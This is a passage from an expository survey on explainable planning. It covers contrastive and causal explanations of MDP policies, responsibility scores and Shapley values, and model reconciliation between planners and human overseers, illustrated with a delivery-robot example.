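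These conflicts hold whatever weight the designer puts on disturbance, so the overseer can accept them without accepting the designer's priorities. But they still depend on the model's probabilities and costs.

In the paper's example, wind can blow an aircraft off course as it tries to avoid a thunderstorm and heavy traffic. The best chance of avoiding the storm is about 78%, but the policy that achieves it avoids the traffic only 17% of the time. Another policy avoids the storm 75% of the time and the traffic 36% of the time. A user who sees both may well give up 3 percentage points on avoiding the storm to double the chance of avoiding the traffic.

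Finding such conflicts is harder than planning in the worst case, unless the complexity classes EXP and NEXP are equal. EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and NEXP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time. For problems described compactly by state factors, deciding whether a non-random policy can satisfy one property is EXP-complete, as is planning, but with two or more properties it is NEXP-complete. If the policy may choose at random, the problem stays in EXP even with multiple properties.

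With 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per benchmark problem, the most successful method found the conflicts in 497 of 1,047 cases, while a standard planner could compute the highest chance of reaching the original goal in 921. Much of the difficulty seems to come from having several objectives at once, because a version that allowed random choices solved only 609. In an industrial task about storing and retrieving parts, the same method solved 50 of 90 cases, none with more than six incoming parts.

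Another method first computes every non-dominated combination of outcomes and then looks up the answer to each question. It solved fewer problems and was usually slower, but once it had computed the combinations, each explanation took a fraction of a second. This method would suit an overseer who wants to ask many questions about the same task.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) let people ask about conflicts in ordinary language, though only for plans whose actions have deterministic outcomes. A language model translates the questions and answers, and a separate program computes the conflicts. Besides "Why not?", users can ask "What if?" and "How?". The answer to "How?" lists the goals they would have to give up.

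In a user study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon. They had 19 possible goals with 224 minimal conflicts, and only they knew how many points each goal was worth. Those who used the language model scored an average of 20.8 out of a possible 27, and those who picked questions from a menu scored 20.5, which was not a reliable difference. However, the language model users rated the explanations as more helpful. The language model correctly classified 91 questions in a sample of 100.

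### Paths proposed with hindsight

It is especially tempting for an overseer to ask "why not?" when they now know something the system couldn't see. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) studies a robot that searches a grid for a missing person. A user can draw the path they would have preferred. The program turns the drawing into a fixed sequence of actions and compares the expected results of that sequence with those of the robot's policy, averaged over all the places where the person might have been.

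In one case, the robot can earn 3 points for visiting a marked location and 500 for finding the person. It finds them after a roundabout search. Knowing where the person was, the user draws a direct path that passes the marked location. That path would have earned 334 points after discounting for delay, compared with the robot's 270. But the averages tell a different story:

| Discounted expected visits | Marked location | Missing person |
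|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 0.036 | 0.731 |
| User's path | 0.684 | 0.296 |

The robot's policy is better because finding the person is worth far more than visiting the marked location, and the direct path usually misses them.

The delivery robot would face the same complaint if it couldn't tell a busy hall from a quiet one. If half of all days were busy, it would find the hall blocked 35% of the time, and taking the hall would cost 2 + 0.35 × 8 = 4.8 on average, slightly less than the 5 for going round. The robot should then take the hall every day, even though the overseer would see on busy days that the detour would have been better.

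Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that a drawn path is an unrealistic foil because it doesn't change with new information. The robot's policy responds to clues about where the person is, as a human searcher would. Part of the policy's advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a plan that nobody would follow. The paper illustrates the method with two cases and has no user study.

### How comparisons mislead

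A weak foil is an alternative that makes the plan look better than it is. A fixed path is one example, and the planner's usual way of completing a foil can also produce one. An overseer who values a point of disturbance at only 0.3 minutes would prefer the detour to "hall, then wait", but would most prefer "hall, then push through". If they see only the comparison with waiting, they will wrongly conclude that the detour suits them best.

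One remedy is to search for a stronger alternative. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which covers systems with continuously changing quantities, repeatedly adjusts the model and replans until it finds an alternative that is competitive on measures such as duration or number of steps. But that alternative may still do poorly on the measures the user cares about.

Showing every alternative isn't practical either. The number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of wishes, and the afternoon planner already had 224. Sukkerd and colleagues keep the list short by showing at most one alternative for each objective, but this may leave out the one the user would have chosen.

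Comparison also takes effort, even when the foil is a single familiar policy. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, taught people a simple policy for moving through a maze, then asked them to predict the moves of a different policy. Participants used either a complete decision tree or a tree marked "same as Alice" wherever the new policy matched the one they had learned. They never did significantly better with the comparative trees, even when those trees had about half as many endpoints. When both trees were large, people answered faster with the complete one. The trees described what the policies did but not why, so the result applies more to summaries than to justifications. The results include only the 51 of 87 people who passed the practice questions.

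The phrase "not worth it" has a different problem, which is that it presents the designer's weights as fact. A correct calculation may then persuade a user who never agreed to those weights. The afternoon planner avoids this by reporting only what is possible and letting the user decide how much each goal matters. The delivery robot could similarly state the trade-off without judging it: "On busy days, pushing through the hall would save 4 minutes for each time I push past people." The overseer can then decide whether that is a good trade.

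## Tracing which parts of the model caused an action

A comparison with the hall shows the overseer what the detour gains and loses, but not which parts of the model the choice depends on. The overseer can find out by changing a part and checking whether the robot would still take the detour. Nashed and colleagues generalize this idea. They treat the planner's calculation as a chain of causes and effects, and search it for the state factors, rewards, probabilities or future states that led to an action. Most earlier methods could explain an action using only one of these four.

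### Causes and responsibility

The method uses a structural causal model. Some of the model's variables form a fixed background, called the context. The others are possible causes and effects, and a set of equations determines their values. In a model of a house fire, for example, oxygen would normally go into the context, because naming it as the cause wouldn't usefully explain the fire.

Suppose the delivery robot at the depot now goes round if the hall is busy or the floor is wet, and otherwise takes the hall. The possible causes of the detour are then the crowd and the wet floor.

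The obvious definition of a cause, something without which the event would not have happened, fails when the hall is both busy and wet. The robot would still go round if only the crowd left or only the floor dried, so neither the crowd nor the wet floor would count as a cause.

Halpern and Pearl's definition, from *Causes and Explanations*, solves this by letting other variables change too. In the version that Nashed and colleagues use, a set of variables X is a weak cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

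- X has its actual value and the event happens.
- Some change to X, together with some change to a set of other variables W, would stop the event.
- Changing W, or any part of it, would not stop the event as long as X kept its actual value.

In the busy, wet hall, let X be the crowd and W the floor. The robot still goes round if only the floor dries, but it takes the hall if the crowd leaves too. The crowd is therefore a weak cause of the robot going round, and by the same reasoning so is the wet floor. An actual cause is a weak cause that contains no smaller weak cause, so the crowd and the wet floor together are a weak cause but not an actual cause.

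The responsibility of a cause is 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the cause makes a difference. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner has responsibility 1, because any one of those voters could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, each vote has responsibility 1/6, because five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote mattered.

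| Hall | Floor | Route | Responsibility of the hall's condition | Responsibility of the floor's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Wet | Round | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Busy | Dry | Round | 1 | 0 |
| Quiet | Wet | Round | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet | Dry | Hall | 1 | 1 |

The overseer can tell from the crowd's score of 1/2 that clearing people out of the hall won't change the route unless someone also dries the floor. The scores in the last row add up to 2, so they aren't probabilities.

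Calculating responsibility requires knowing all the facts. When some are uncertain, Chockler and Halpern average the responsibility score over the possible situations and call the result the degree of blame. If the hall is busy and the floor is equally likely to be wet or dry, the crowd's degree of blame is 0.75.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2^k may sometimes fit our intuitions better, where k is the number of other changes. Each voter in the 11–0 election would then score 1/32 instead of 1/6, though the crowd and the wet floor would still score 1/2. However, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the original score matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

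The definition of a cause has also changed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) would treat the crowd and the wet floor as two parts of a single cause. Nashed and colleagues support two older definitions and omit this one. The robot can avoid the dispute by telling the overseer, "The hall is busy and the floor is wet, and either would have been enough."

### Turning the planner's calculation into a graph

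Nashed and colleagues build two causal models of an MDP. The first handles state factors and has three layers, in which the factors determine the state and the state determines the action. The rewards and probabilities are part of the context, so the policy is fixed.

This model can show that the crowd led to the detour, but not why avoiding a crowd is a good idea, so it provides only what-explanations.

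The second model provides why-explanations. Its possible causes are the rewards, the transition probabilities and the values of states, and its equations are those of value iteration. The rewards and probabilities determine the values of later states, which affect the values of earlier ones, and so on back to the current action. (The paper's equation for choosing an action leaves out the immediate reward. A robot that used it as printed would go round even a quiet hall, so a programmer should compare full action values.)

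At the busy depot, the robot would switch to the hall if the chance of being blocked fell from 0.6 to below 0.375, where the two routes tie. The 0.6 is therefore a cause of the detour, but the 0.1 chance for a quiet hall isn't, because changing it doesn't affect this choice.

The disturbance weight, w, is more complicated because, as noted earlier, it also affects what a blocked robot should do. Being blocked is worth −4 − 4w if the robot waits and −1 − 10w if it pushes through. The busy hall is then worth

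−4.4 − 2.4w if a blocked robot waits

−2.6 − 6w if a blocked robot pushes through

The first value equals −5 at w = 0.25 and the second at w = 0.4. If the planner recomputes the policy, the robot switches to the hall at w = 0.4, because below 0.5 it would push through when blocked. If the robot must always wait when blocked, it switches only at w = 0.25.

These two analyses differ by one operation in the causal graph. The full graph takes the larger of the two action values in the blocked state. If the analyst replaces this with the value of waiting, the graph evaluates only a fixed policy. A designer who plans to change the weight and rerun the planner needs the answer 0.4, while 0.25 would be correct if a building rule forbade pushing. Nashed and colleagues note that their graph can handle such requirements on later actions, but they didn't use this feature in their experiments.

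The designer can also move variables into the context, which speeds up the search but rules them out as causes. If all the rewards were in the context, the search could identify the chance of being blocked as a cause of the detour, but not the designer's weight.

In one test, the method exposed a badly chosen reward. A simulated robot could travel to any of four goals and stop for repairs on the way. When the robot lost 1 point for each repair, the rewards at two of the goals were causes of its decision to turn left. When it gained 2 points for each repair instead, only one of those rewards was a cause, because the robot could collect points by repairing itself repeatedly and would never travel to the other goal.

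### When the analysis is exact

A causal graph of this kind can't contain loops, but the delivery robot's calculation does. The value of being blocked depends on itself, because a failed wait leaves the robot blocked. If a task has a limited number of decisions, a program can remove the loops by making a separate copy of each state for each step. Nashed and colleagues prove that the resulting graph preserves the causes and effects in the planner's reasoning.

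The search also works only if each variable has a limited number of possible values, so the program divides rewards and probabilities into levels. If it tested the probability of blocking in steps of 0.1, it would find that the choice changes somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4, but not exactly where.

The delivery robot's trip has no fixed limit, so the designer has to cut the graph off somewhere. A graph with two decisions wrongly sends the robot into the busy hall, as does value iteration stopped after two passes. With three decisions, the graph correctly predicts the detour but puts the critical blocking probability at 0.5 instead of 0.375. With ten decisions, the error is less than 0.001.

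For tasks without a limit, Nashed and colleagues also offer a rougher method. It keeps only influences that run from states farther in the future to nearer ones, so it deletes the blocked state's influence on itself. That would be a poor approximation for the delivery robot, because repeated waits make the busy hall a bad choice.

### The MeanRESP algorithm

MeanRESP finds weak causes and scores them at the same time. For state factors, it works like this:

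1. Choose a set of factors X to test, and start with no changes to any other factor.
2. List every combination of values that the other factors under consideration, W, could have.
3. For each combination, check that the action stays the same while X keeps its actual value, even if only some of the changes to W happen. If the action changes, skip the combination.
4. Otherwise, try every other value of X and count how many change the action.
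5. If any do, X is a weak cause, so calculate its score and stop. If none do, let one more factor change and return to step 2.

The score is

ρ = σ / (t (1 + β))

where β is the number of factors in W and t is the number of combinations in step 2. For each combination, the program works out what fraction of X's possible values change the action, and σ is the sum of these fractions.

In the busy, wet hall, changing the crowd alone does not change the route, so the program also varies the floor. The floor can be wet or dry, so t = 2. The crowd makes no difference if the floor stays wet, but if it is dry, one of the crowd's two possible values changes the route, which adds 1/2. The crowd's score is 0.5 / (2 × 2) = 0.125.

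This is much lower than the responsibility of 1/2 because MeanRESP also accounts for how many of the possible values would change the action. When the floor is dry, the crowd's score is 0.5 instead of 1. The order is the same in this example, but a score of 0.125 doesn't mean that seven other factors would have to change. Nashed and colleagues describe other ways to average the scores and find no reason in principle to prefer one of them.

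The exact algorithm becomes very slow as the number of factors and values grows. A faster version tests random combinations instead of all of them. It never reports a false cause, because a score rises above zero only when the program finds a change that affects the action. It can miss a real cause, but the probability of missing it after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ, where ρ is the cause's score. For a score of 0.125, that is about 7% after 20 samples.

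The sampled version finds strong causes first. For a program that classified members of the US Congress by their votes on 16 issues, it identified the two most important votes after 10 samples but needed 95 to put the top five in the right order.

To find important future states, Nashed and colleagues use beam search, which looks ahead one step at a time and keeps only the few most influential states at each step. They measure the influence of a possible next state s′ as

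I(s, s′) = |P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)| / |V(s)|

On a quiet day, the blocked state's influence on the depot is 0.1 × 8 / 2.8 = 0.29. On a busy day it is 0, because the policy takes the detour and never reaches the blocked state. The search would therefore miss the state that justifies the detour. The program would have to run the same search for the hall to find it.

An influential state doesn't have to be likely. In another test with the self-repairing robot, turning left had a 0.6 probability of leading towards a goal worth −50, but the search gave the top rank to a less likely goal worth 80.

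### Which explanations people preferred

Nashed and colleagues showed 189 people in the United States and Canada three clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After each clip, participants ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand what the car did. All seven had the form "The car did this because…".

Four of the seven explanations came from the causal method, one for each part of the MDP it can use to explain an action. The other three came from adapted versions of older methods: Elizalde and colleagues' search for the most relevant state factor, Khan and colleagues' reward-based explanations, and Wang and colleagues' explanations based on the likelihood of events.

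| Place | Method | What the explanation cites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tie) | Causal | Current state factors |
| 1 (tie) | Causal | Future states |
| 3 | Elizalde and colleagues | Current state factors |
| 4 (tie) | Causal | Rewards |
| 4 (tie) | Causal | Transition probabilities |
| 6 | Khan and colleagues | Rewards |
| 7 | Wang and colleagues | Likelihood of events |

The causal version beat the older method of each type. There was no older method for future states in the study.

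The type of information an explanation cited also mattered a lot. Participants ranked the older method, which cites state factors, above the causal explanations that cited rewards or probabilities. When the researchers compared types of information regardless of method, state factors came first, future states second, and rewards and probabilities tied for last. The gap between the first two may exist because the researchers counted each participant's highest-ranked explanation of each type, which gave state factors two chances to rank highly and future states only one. When compared directly, the causal explanations that cited state factors and those that cited future states tied.

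It is also hard to tell how much of the preference was for causal reasoning and how much was for detail. In one example, the older method's explanation for a move to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal version included two more facts: the car would hit something in that lane in about 2 seconds, and the right lane was empty. Most people would probably prefer the second explanation regardless of how the program found the extra facts.

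The p-values, all below 0.0001, probably overstate the certainty. The statistical test assumes independent rankings, but each participant ranked all seven explanations three times. Even so, the order is clear enough that a different test seems unlikely to reverse it.

A bigger limitation is that the study measured how helpful participants found the explanations. They didn't have to predict what the car would do next or spot a bad decision, so the results don't show which explanations gave them a better understanding. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports have weaknesses and that their simulation wasn't very realistic. The lack of realism also affects their comparison of drivers and passengers, which used the same simulator.

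One of the two most popular types of explanation refers only to the current state, so an overseer can't use it to tell whether the policy is good.

### Shapley values

Shapley values are a common alternative to responsibility scores. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory as a way to divide a team's winnings. Each member receives the amount they add to the winnings by joining, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

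Shapley values can explain a policy by dividing a quantity among the state factors. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses them to explain a system's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and its predictions of those outcomes. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the quantity divided in the first two cases. For behaviour, it is the difference between the probability of an action given the full state and its probability given no information about the state. For outcomes, it is the corresponding difference in expected total reward.

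Suppose all four combinations of hall and floor are equally common. If we don't know the state of either, the chance that the robot goes round is 0.75. In a busy, wet hall the chance is 1, so a difference of 0.25 is divided between the two factors.

| Situation | Factor | Responsibility | MeanRESP score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy and wet | Busy hall | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Busy and wet | Wet floor | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
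| Busy and dry | Busy hall | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Busy and dry | Dry floor | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

The dry floor has a negative Shapley value because it makes the detour less likely. Responsibility scores can't show this, since they are 0 for anything that isn't a cause. But the overseer can't tell from either a Shapley value of 0.125 or the MeanRESP score that the route would change only if both the crowd and the water were gone. An explanation should therefore name the other changes required instead of giving only a score.

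Nashed and colleagues show that the sampled version of their score is closely related to the Shapley value. The sampled score gives less weight to cases that require more changes, and ignores those in which the other changes alone would have altered the action. They also state that a single factor's Shapley value is never lower than its responsibility score. The dry floor is a counterexample to this claim, and their proof is flawed because it does not account for negative contributions.

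The comparison covered 60 states in each of four simulated tasks. On average, switching methods changed about 10–20% of the list of top few factors. The definition of a cause could matter as much as the choice between responsibility and Shapley values. In a taxi task, scores from the two older definitions of cause had a correlation of only 0.39 with each other, while scores from one of them had a correlation of 0.71 with the Shapley values.

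Shapley values are practical for a policy stored in a neural network because a program can calculate them by changing the inputs and observing the actions. But neither Shapley values nor the causal method can trace the network's actions back to the rewards and probabilities, because the network doesn't contain these as separate variables. An MDP planner does, so the causal method can use them.

### Sampling futures that involve other agents

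On a road, what one car does depends on what the others do, and the situation changes from second to second. A causal graph of all these influences could become enormous, and the program might have to keep rebuilding it. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a program called CEMA that avoids this. It needs no causal graph, only a model that can simulate what might happen next:

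1. Go back to a moment before the action in question.
2. Simulate 100 possible futures in which the other vehicles may behave differently.
3. For each future, record whether the car took the action and what rewards it received.
4. Subtract the average rewards in futures without the action from those in futures with it. The largest difference suggests what the action was for.
5. Train a simple statistical model to predict the action from what the vehicles did. The features with the largest weights become the external causes.

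The last step follows a psychological theory that people imagine alternatives and pick out the causes that most consistently accompany the outcome. In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. When the passenger asks why, CEMA answers that changing lanes will reduce the time to the car's goal. If the passenger then asks why changing lanes is faster, CEMA answers that the other vehicle will be slower.

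The program analyses the time before the action separately from the time during and after it. The other vehicle was faster than the car at first and slower later, so a single average over the whole period could have hidden both facts.

For the delivery robot, the starting point of the simulations would matter a lot, because the policy always takes the detour from the busy depot. The simulations would sometimes have to use the hall instead, for comparison. With enough simulations of both routes, the detour would take 0.6 minutes longer and avoid 2.4 points of disturbance, the same figures as in the comparison by reward components.

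If the program instead went back to before anyone knew whether the hall would be busy, all the detours would come from busy days and all the trips through the hall from quiet ones. The detour would then look like a bad decision, because it would seem to take 2.6 minutes longer and avoid only 0.4 points. Gyevnar and colleagues reduce this risk by going back only to just before the action when they compare rewards.

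CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in four driving scenarios. It still found the main causes when the researchers raised the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which gave it 180 features to consider. Its answers also changed little when the researchers made its predictions of other vehicles less accurate.

In a user study, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations alongside the best ones other participants had written. CEMA's scored 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale, which was not a reliable difference. Matching good human explanations is still an achievement for a program that fills in sentences automatically, but this study too measured only how good the explanations seemed.

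Participants who had already seen the explanations also reported slightly more trust in autonomous vehicles than those who hadn't, by 0.11 points. However, only five of the 30 explanations for each scenario came from CEMA and people wrote the rest, so the difference in trust can't show how much CEMA's explanations contributed.

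## Explaining when the overseer and the planner have different models

A correct justification can fail if the overseer has a different model of the task. Suppose the overseer thinks that people block a busy hall only 20% of the time. In their model the hall is worth −2 − 0.2 × 8 = −3.6, so the detour, worth −5, looks like a mistake. Telling them that the detour has a higher value than the hall won't help, because that is false in their model.

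Model reconciliation explains such a choice by looking for the smallest set of corrections to the overseer's model that makes the planner's choice look right to them. Here the only correction needed is that people block a busy hall 60% of the time. The overseer can then work out the −6.8 without further help.

### Corrections to a plan without chance

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for deterministic planning, where every action has one known outcome. In its example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees a pointless step in the plan. Adding the correction "moving requires a tucked arm" to the person's model makes the plan the best one in that model too.

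The program finds the smallest explanation like this:

1. Start with the person's model and list every point on which it differs from the planner's.
2. Correct one point at a time, then two, and so on.
3. After each change, check whether any plan in the corrected model is cheaper than the robot's.
4. Stop at the first model in which none is.

In block-stacking problems with 10 differences between the models, two or three corrections were enough. In delivery-planning problems with five differences, the program needed four or five corrections. The search takes much longer when the models differ more. On four block-stacking problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with 10.

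A minimal explanation can stop working when the overseer learns something else. Suppose an overseer has three false beliefs: that people block a busy hall 20% of the time, that waiting never works, and that the detour takes 8 minutes. Correcting the first makes the hall worth −2 − 0.6 × 11 = −8.6 in their model, so the detour, at −8, looks right. Later they see a robot wait successfully and learn that half of all waits work. The hall is now worth −6.8, and the detour looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second, usually longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the overseer learns about the remaining differences between the models. Here it would also include the detour's true length.

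There can also be several smallest explanations. If an overseer thinks that people block a busy hall 40% of the time and that waiting works two times in three, correcting either belief is enough to explain the policy. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value equivalent corrections differently, so a program that picks one at random may pick the less helpful one.

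Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues later tested the approach on people, in a paper with the same main title and the subtitle *An Empirical Study*. They first asked 22 people to explain a rescue robot's route to a teammate with an outdated map. Most of those with no length limit marked every difference between the maps, while most of those who had to be brief marked only the differences that made the route the best one.

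In the second study, 27 people judged whether a robot's routes were the best available, and could give up a few points for an explanation. Those who asked for one usually judged correctly. But about 40% of the time, people didn't ask even though the route was not the best on their own map. When the route was the best on their map, they still asked about a third of the time.

The theory assumes that the person can find the best plan in their own model, which *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges isn't necessarily true. An overseer may accept a detour that their own beliefs would rule out because they haven't worked out the best plan. An overseer's not asking questions is therefore poor evidence that their model agrees with the planner's.

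### Corrections to an MDP

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo et al., 2019) extends the definition to MDPs. The person's model can now differ from the planner's in its transition probabilities, rewards or discount factor. Each correction replaces one of the person's numbers with the planner's.

Corrections that explain a whole policy must make every action the best one in the person's model, while corrections that explain behaviour the person has just watched only have to make that behaviour a plausible result of some optimal policy. An overseer who thinks that waiting never works and that people rarely block a busy hall needs only the 60% figure to accept one detour. To accept the whole policy, they must also learn that half of all waits work, because otherwise they would expect a blocked robot to push through.

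Three overseers with quite different mistakes could all expect the robot to take a busy hall:

| The overseer's mistake | Busy hall in their model | What they expect of a blocked robot | The correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks people block the hall 20% of the time | −3.6 | Wait | The rate is 60% |
| Ignores disturbance | −2.6 | Push through | A point of disturbance counts as much as a minute |
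| Halves the weight of each later step | −3.6 | Wait | Later costs count in full |

All three value the detour at −5 and are surprised by it. Each correction works for only one of them, because the other two already know that fact. The first and third give the hall the same value, so asking them how good the hall is wouldn't show which mistake each had made. Someone with the first two mistakes would need both corrections, because after only one the hall would still look better than the detour.

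### Learning which corrections help

In practice nobody has a written copy of the overseer's model. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid the need for one by learning how people react to corrections. They prepare a set of short messages about the planner's model, show people steps of the robot's behaviour along with some of the messages, and ask whether each step makes sense. A decision tree then learns to predict the answers. To explain a new sequence of steps, the program chooses the set of messages M that minimises

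cost of M + α × (number of steps that would still surprise the person)

where α sets how much a surprise matters compared with a longer explanation.

In simulations, the researchers created artificial users by randomly changing three parameters of the robot's model. A simple decision tree predicted these users' reactions well in all three test tasks.

They then recruited 45 people online to watch a warehouse robot that takes fragile boxes to an inspection station. Everyone started with the same facts and received seven messages one by one, in random order. The researchers excluded seven people who had found nothing odd in the first trip. For the other 38, the tree scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests it on answers it hadn't learned from. A high score is easier to reach if people find most steps normal, because always predicting "normal" would then score well too.

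More tellingly, the tree found a shorter explanation than the formal definition allows. It predicted that the message "fragile boxes need inspection at the station" would be enough, because people could work out that this box was fragile. But the study tested only whether the program could predict people's reactions, not whether the chosen messages helped anyone judge the robot.

The method also assumes that new users have the same beliefs as the people it learned from. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) drops this assumption. Its program groups people who need similar messages into types and learns a separate model of each type's reactions. For a new person, it starts with a probability for each type and updates these probabilities after every reaction. It treats the choice of messages as a partially observable MDP in which the person's type is the hidden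 part of the state. It may therefore delay a message to see whether the person is surprised without it, because their reaction reveals their type.

In a study with 40 people, half received these personalised messages and half received messages chosen to satisfy every type at once.

| | Personalised | For every type |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to finish | 101 | 120 |
| Steps that still looked wrong | 0.65 | 1.45 |
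| Quiz score (out of 4) | 3.45 | 2.6 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the conditions favoured the method. The researchers gave each participant one of five sets of false beliefs, and the program had learned from simulated users with exactly those beliefs. Real overseers may have beliefs that match none of the five sets.

The delivery robot can narrow down the overseer's mistake by asking, "What should I do if people block my way?" An overseer who ignores disturbance will answer "push through", while an overseer who makes either of the other two mistakes will answer "wait". The robot can then tell those two apart by asking how often people block a busy hall. With only three possible mistakes, it could also just give all three corrections, so the questions are useful mainly when there are dozens of possible mistakes.

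Other methods start from different information. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), where models are written as logical rules, the robot learns the person's beliefs through dialogue. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how the person's model differs from the robot's, based on the wording of the person's question. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021) assumes that the person is mistaken about the rewards, so it could help the overseer who ignores disturbance but not the one who believes the 20% figure.

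### Searching for a world in which the person would be right

An overseer may find it easier to describe the behaviour they expected than the beliefs behind it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that takes this expected behaviour and changes the robot's MDP until the behaviour is optimal. The program then outputs the change as the explanation.

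In one example, a taxi drives away from its passenger. The program first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but the taxi still drives away. Next, the program removes the need for fuel, and the taxi heads straight for the passenger. The likely explanation is that the observer didn't know the taxi had to refuel.

The possible changes, called transforms, include ignoring a state factor, removing a condition on an action, keeping only an action's most likely outcome, and letting the system choose which outcome occurs. The program searches the changed models in order of distance from the original, measured by the number of single changes. For each candidate, it must find out how the system would act, which can mean retraining the system from scratch.

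The program can reduce the work by starting each round of training from the policy it has already learned and updating the states affected by the change first. It can also test a group of changes together, such as removing every wall, and skip the individual changes if the group has no effect. This can miss the best explanation, because a group may have no effect even though one of the changes would have an effect on its own.

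The researchers tested 12 environments, with explanations of up to three changes. The full search matched the expected behaviour most closely, but in one environment it took more than seven times as long as the search with both shortcuts. The faster search matched at least 84% of the expected behaviour on average in every environment with a single system to explain, but it lost up to 10% when several systems acted together.

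The "observers" in these tests were programs with incomplete models, so the results show that the search works but not that people would understand its answers. The program also finds a change that would make the person's expectation right, which may not be the person's actual mistake. For example, the delivery robot would take a busy hall if it could choose how each action turned out, making the hall worth −2, or if disturbance didn't count, making it worth −2.6. Both are single changes, so the search can't choose between them.

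Asking the overseer for more of the behaviour they expect can settle this. If they also expect a blocked robot to wait, the second change no longer fits their expectations, because a robot that ignored disturbance would push through.

### When no policy is good enough

Sometimes the overseer expects something that no policy can deliver. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) covers three such cases in stochastic problems: no policy can reach the goal at all, none can reach it with a high enough probability, or none can reach it at a low enough cost.

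Their method uses a simplified version of the task as the explanation. Every simplification is optimistic, meaning it can only lower the cost or raise the chance of success. If the task is impossible in the simplified version, it is therefore also impossible in the full model.

In their example, a robot can't bake a cake because there is no whisk. The program drops the details of the robot's movements, lets the robot choose the outcome of each action, replaces the cake with an earlier milestone (the batter), and removes actions irrelevant to the task. The robot still can't make batter. The program then shows the person one attempt, which fails at the mixing step.

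Suppose the delivery robot's overseer asks why busy trips can't average 1.5 minutes. The robot can answer that the trip would take 2 minutes even if nobody ever blocked the hall. That answer doesn't explain why trips can't average 2.5 minutes, so for that question the explanation has to include the 60% chance of being blocked. With that chance included, the lowest possible average is 2.6 minutes, which the robot achieves by going through the hall and pushing past anyone in the way.

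In a test with 180 participants, a system explained why a journey to an airport couldn't take less than an hour. Those who correctly answered a question about it took 238 seconds on average with the fully simplified model and 394 with the original. But 90% of those who saw the original model found the explanation satisfying, compared with 85% of those who saw the simplified one. The average search for a suitable simplification took about one second in one set of problems and over three hours in another.

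### When the planner is the one who is wrong

Suppose people actually block a busy hall only 20% of the time. The robot's explanation still describes the planner's reasoning accurately, but the decision is wrong because each busy trip costs 5 when it could cost 3.6.

Model reconciliation would make things worse here because it would replace the overseer's correct figure with the planner's false one. The method requires corrections to agree with the planner's model but doesn't check that model against the world. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow for a person who rejects the correction and negotiates a change to the robot's model instead. An overseer needs that option, so the robot should present the 60% as its assumption rather than a fact.

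The explanation should also say how wrong the assumption could be before the choice would change: "I went round because I expect people to block a busy hall 60% of the time. Below 37.5%, I would go through." An overseer who has watched the hall may not know the exact rate but may be sure it is well below one trip in three.

The robot's records can't show which rate is right, because its policy never takes it into a busy hall. The error could last for years without any observation contradicting it. Somebody has to watch the hall or send the robot through it on purpose. Two blocked trips in a test of 10 would be about 28 times as likely at a true blocking rate of 20% as at 60%.

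What to check and what to change depends on the kind of error:

| What the explanation reveals | How to check it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reports a busy hall that is empty | Look at the hall | The sensor |
| It expects people to block the hall 60% of the time | Count blockages | The transition probability |
| It counts a point of disturbance as a minute | Ask the people it disturbs and whoever sets its priorities | The reward |
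| It doesn't mention that workmen have closed the corridor | Compare its reasons with what the overseer knows | The model, by adding the missing factor |

The last row describes the kind of gap that students found in the course adviser, which had no information about their interests. This kind is the hardest to spot because the overseer has to notice that something is missing.

Counting can't settle a disagreement about rewards. If the people in the hall mind the robot so little that a point of disturbance is worth less than 0.4 minutes to them, then the overseer was right to want the hall and the designer's weight was wrong. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they can see the gaps in its understanding of their goals. They propose an experiment to compare ways of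 showing these gaps.

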